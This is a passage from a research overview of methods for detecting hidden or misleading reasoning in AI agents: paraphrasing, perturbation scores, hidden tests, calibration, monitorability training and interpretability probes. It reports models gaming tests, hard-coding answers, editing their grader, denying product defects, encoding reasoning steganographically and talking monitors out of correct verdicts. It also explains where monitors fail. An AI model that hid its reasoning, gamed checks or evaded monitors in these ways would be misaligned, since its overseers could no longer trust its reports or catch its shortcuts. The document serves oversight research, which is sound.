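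Developers can also use paraphrasing to test for hidden codes. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger took 10,000 correct maths solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older Claude model paraphrase them. He trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were almost equally accurate on new problems, which suggests that the reasoning didn't depend on a code in its wording. Roger estimated that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any such code. On that assumption, a code could contribute at most five times the small difference in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points, whereas removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. He noted that a code carried by meaning would have survived the paraphrasing.

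Anthropic later used the method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that either result is ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or just damaged the reasoning. They had deliberately taught the codes they studied, and a code that emerged by itself might be messier and easier to break.

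Paraphrasing each passage while the agent is still working would stop it from using a surface code, but can also distract it. In an exploratory test, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, before any paraphrasing.

A better paraphraser would translate a code instead of destroying it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to reword coin-flip reasoning so that an outside model could use it, and penalised rewordings that changed the original model's answer. This nearly closed the steganographic gap. However, the training relied on a task with known answers and a model known to use code words, which an operator looking for an unknown code would not have.

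### Removing, rewording and replacing the reasoning

Rewording is more informative when combined with two other changes. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, took a model's reasoning and final answer and measured how much the probability of that answer changed when they altered the reasoning in three ways:

- **Reliance:** they removed the reasoning.
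- **Paraphrasability:** they reworded it without changing its meaning.
- **Substitutability:** they replaced it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem.

Three faults should each produce a different pattern: encoded reasoning, internalised reasoning (the model needs to write something, but the words don't matter) and post-hoc reasoning (the model has already settled on its answer).

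| Type of reasoning | Reasoning removed | Reasoning reworded | Reasoning replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Answer becomes less likely |
| Encoded | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely |
| Internalised | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No firm expectation | No firm expectation |

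If p is the original probability of the answer and p′ its probability without the reasoning, the score for reliance is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

A score near 1 means the model needed its reasoning, and a score near 0 means it didn't. The other two scores use the same formula, but the sign is reversed for paraphrasability, so encoded reasoning gives a negative paraphrasability score. The scores can exaggerate small changes when the model is very confident. A fall from 99% to 95% gives about 0.67, while a fall from 50% to 30% gives only 0.27. Comparing a score with the same model's usual scores is therefore safer than interpreting it alone.

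The researchers tested the measures by training copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to show each fault on three kinds of puzzle. Each measure detected the fault it was meant for, and the difference from a healthy copy generally grew during training. On one puzzle, however, the paraphrasability signal was clearest early on and then weakened, so a developer who tested only the finished model might have underestimated the problem. The faults were also blatant, since the encoding model had its codebook in the prompt and the post-hoc model had the correct answer.

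Semantic camouflage would probably get a high reliance score, meaning that the agent's decision depends on its written reasoning. If an agent talks itself into a bad decision in plain English, removing or replacing its argument changes the decision, but rewording the argument doesn't, which is also why paraphrasing fails against camouflage. If the delivery agent had decided to store the answers before it wrote anything, its reliance score would be low. But an honest agent would also score low when explaining a task easy enough to do without reasoning, so a low score would show that the explanation made no difference but wouldn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

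The measures take little compute, and developers could run them repeatedly during training. But they require the model's probabilities for its answers, which outside users of commercial models often can't get. Removing or replacing text can also confuse a model that expects a particular format, and that confusion may look like a fault.

### Evidence from outside the text

The natural check on a persuasive account is evidence the agent didn't write. In the delivery example, the company could keep a second set of orders that the agent never sees and run the finished function on them. A function that stores twenty answers would fail, whether the agent's account had admitted the shortcut, encoded it, excused it or left it out.

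Hidden tests can catch many hacks that a monitor misses. In their work on training for monitorability, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues started with a coding model that had learned to conceal its shortcuts. On new problems, 86% of its programs passed the tests it could see but failed a fuller, hidden set. A monitor given only the model's reasoning flagged 1.4% of those programs. The comparison is biased toward the tests, because the researchers used them to define what counted as a hack, but it shows how little the reasoning revealed.

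The agent must not have access to the tests. When o3 could edit the function that graded its work, a pass was not evidence that the work was correct. Someone also has to write tests that cover the likely shortcuts, because an agent that stored answers for common orders and used a poor rule for the rest might pass a small set of tests.

Inspecting the finished work can catch problems that no one wrote a test for. A reviewer who opened the delivery function would notice that it contains no pricing rule. Inspection takes more skill and time than running a test, and the reviewer needs to know what the company asked for.

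A monitor can also judge the actions before it sees the reasoning, so the agent has no chance to argue first. This matters most for weak monitors. The small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments often withdrew a correct verdict after reading the agent's argument. Monitors usually do better with the reasoning, though, so removing it altogether would be a mistake. The operator could instead score each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either score is high. This takes more computation and raises more false alarms. If each score flags 5% of harmless runs and the two rarely flag the same ones, together they flag nearly 10%.

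When a decision has no correct answer to test against, an operator can still vary the input, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality on the loan applications. Nobody had to read the summaries for that test. The method works only if someone already suspects that nationality matters, or has the patience to vary many other details.

This kind of evidence is unavailable for much important work. A strategy memo or a research finding may have no quick test, which is one reason sabotage of AI safety research is hard to catch. According to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, an auditor who judges a text by the decisions it leads to must be able to replay the text, observe the response without irreversible consequences, and see the effect within the test period. They think a model's reasoning usually meets these conditions, because developers can replay it in a controlled environment. The conditions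 may not be met when an agent transfers money on a live system or plants a flaw that has no effect until next year.

A failed test is enough reason to reject the function, but it doesn't show whether the agent was dishonest or incompetent.

### Calibrating on honest runs

A monitor's score means little unless the operator knows how the same agent scores when it behaves well. To calibrate the monitor, the operator collects runs that people or hidden tests have shown to be harmless, scores them, and sets the threshold so that few of them raise an alarm. Different kinds of work may need separate thresholds, since reasoning about a difficult science question may look odd more often than reasoning about a spreadsheet.

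Liu and colleagues similarly use their three measures to compare each altered model with its own healthy starting point. They use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Suppose honest runs average −0.05 on paraphrasability with a spread of 0.10, and a later version of the agent averages −0.25 with the same spread. Then d is 0.20/0.10, or 2, which is a large shift even though −0.25 might be normal for another model.

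Calibration helps most with unreadable text, because the value of an alarm for such text depends on how often honest runs set it off. It can reveal steganography only if the hidden messages disturb some feature that the monitor measures. For camouflage, calibration shows how often honest agents give a particular explanation, but the operator also needs to know how often dishonest agents give it, and has to learn that from bad runs caught by other means.

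Showing that a monitor has a low false-positive rate can take many honest runs. If the monitor raises no alarms on n independent honest runs, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Sixty runs are enough to show a rate below 5%, but showing a rate below 1 in 10,000, which a large company might need, takes 30,000. Most organisations could not check that many runs by hand, so they would have to rely on tests, or on a sample that may contain a few undetected bad runs.

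Contamination of the sample is a particular problem with camouflage. Reviewers are most likely to accept a bad run as honest when it has a good excuse, and every such run in the sample makes the excuse look more normal. Liu and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they assume that the original model's reasoning was healthy and have no independent way to confirm it.

### Training the agent to be monitorable

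Developers can also try to change what the agent writes. Earlier attempts to do this by rewarding the agent when a monitor judged it correctly brought limited and inconsistent gains, and rewarding a monitor's approval has taught models to fool the monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output easier to predict. Their method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

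For each prompt x, the model makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for an attempt is

r = (1 / length of o) × [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z′) over all the attempts)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. Suppose there are two attempts and one produces hard-coded answers. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the bracket is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both attempts contain the same general derivation of a pricing rule, the output is equally likely after either, and the bracket is zero. The training therefore favours reasoning that distinguishes a hard-coded solution from a real one.

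Two additions make the training safer. The researchers cap the highest rewards, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer and has to improve the rest. They also limit how much the model's outputs after a given chain of thought can differ from the original model's. This makes it harder for the model to raise its reward by giving existing phrases new private meanings, such as using a phrase that used to precede honest code to signal hard-coding.

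The researchers tested the method on the model that had learned to conceal its hacks. The catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also hacked much less. The table converts the average rates into approximate counts for 1,000 programs.

| | Before training | After training, with the constraint | After training, without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
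| Hacks | 863 | 266 | 107 |
| Hacks caught | 12 | 99 | 58 |
| Hacks missed | 851 | 167 | 49 |
| Harmless programs flagged | 4 | 29 | 179 |
| Fully correct programs | 112 | 486 | 207 |

Missed hacks fell mostly because the model hacked less often. The researchers found that it had mainly shifted towards reasoning that already led to correct code, rather than admitting to the same hacks. That is good for the developer, but it matters to an operator that the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining hacks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because when the researchers rewarded length alone until the chains of thought were about as long, the catch rate reached only 3.9%.

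Dropping the constraint raised the catch rate further, to 54.5%, because the model could pursue informative reasoning regardless of how its outputs changed. That freedom also made its programs less reliable. About 69% failed even the visible tests, and since a hack has to pass those tests, all of these programs counted as harmless. The false-positive rate rose to 20.1%, perhaps partly because the monitor flagged failed attempts to cheat. In a related run that kept the constraint but not the cap on rewards, the monitor flagged many chains of thought that stated a plan to treat the visible tests as special cases, even though the code didn't work. The researchers didn't establish whether this also explains the 20.1%, which is an average of only three runs that varied widely.

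The constraint isn't always an advantage. In another test, a customer-service model had learned to deny product defects. Training without the constraint stopped the denials. Training with it only cut them from 56% to 25% of cases, though it also raised the monitor's catch rate on the rest from 40% to 93%.

This training seems useful against misleading descriptions that don't match the code, since the coding model's descriptions matched its programs more often afterwards. It should do much less against a good excuse, because an agent that openly says it will store twenty results, and calls that sensible engineering, has already made its output predictable and would earn a high reward.

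The constraint also works only partly against codes. It discourages new private meanings, but the model calculates the reward, so a code it already understands would count as informative. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues describe tandem training, which addresses this more directly. During training, a weaker model writes some of the words in the stronger model's reasoning, so the stronger model must reason in a way the weaker one can continue. This made the stronger model less accurate, though still better than the weaker one.

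Only a developer can train the agent, and the benefits may not last. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains survive more training or deliberate attempts at evasion. They also leave long tasks with many actions to future work, because calculating the reward for those would take a lot of computation.

### Reading internal activity

Rewording and calibration cannot recover reasoning that an agent leaves out of its text. Tools that read the model's internal activations can look for information that is not in the text.

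The simplest are activation probes, which learn from labelled examples. In the same study, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used unfinished reasoning to predict whether a model's reply to a harmful request would be safe. Before monitorability training, a probe's average accuracy across safe and unsafe replies was 4 to 8 percentage points higher than that of the better of two language models reading the text. The training improved both methods. But a probe detects only what it has learned to detect, and nobody has a large set of labelled examples of sincere-sounding excuses.

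*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible tool. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two models train together, with higher rewards for better reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

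That confirmation matters because the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or easy to understand. They became more informative during training anyway, but in principle the two models could develop a private code. A monitor that reads the descriptions still has to judge them, so elicitation error remains.

For camouflage, the agent's internal activations may reveal a purpose that its account leaves out or misstates. If the delivery agent's activations suggested that it was trying to avoid writing the pricing rule, its talk of known cases would be much less convincing. If the agent really believed its excuse, its activations might not conflict with its account.

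Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into tools that read models' internal activity because models don't always write out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. They also require access to the model's activations, so a company that rents an agent through an online service has to depend on the developer to run them.

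### The checks side by side

Researchers have tested paraphrasing and the three measures against codes, but most of the table's entries for camouflage are inferences from how each check works. AISI cautioned in December 2026 that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

| Check | Unreadable encoding | Steganography | Semantic camouflage | Main cost or limit |
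|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Depends on whether the paraphraser can translate or break the code | Can disrupt signals in layout and wording, but not in meaning | Leaves the misleading claim intact | Can damage content and distract the agent |
| Reliance, paraphrasability and substitutability | Detected codes in artificial tests | Should detect codes in wording, but not in meaning | Probably looks healthy | Needs answer probabilities and a trusted baseline |
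| Hidden tests and inspection of the work | Effective if the result is checkable | Effective if the result is checkable | Effective if the result is checkable | Tests take effort to write and must stay secret |
| Judging actions without the reasoning | Loses little, since the monitor couldn't read the text | Removes the cover story | Removes the excuse | Ambiguous actions stay ambiguous, and a second score adds false alarms |
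| Calibration on honest runs | Shows whether odd text is rare enough to justify an alarm | Helps only if the hiding disturbs something measurable | Shows how often honest agents give the same explanation | Needs many verified runs for each version of the agent |
| Training for monitorability | Discourages new codes, but may preserve old ones | Discourages new codes, but may preserve old ones | Makes accounts match outputs, but does little about excuses | Only the developer can do it, and the gains may not last |
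| Reading internal activity | May recover what the text hides | May recover what the text hides | May reveal a purpose that the agent misstates | Needs access to activations, and isn't yet reliable enough as a primary defence |
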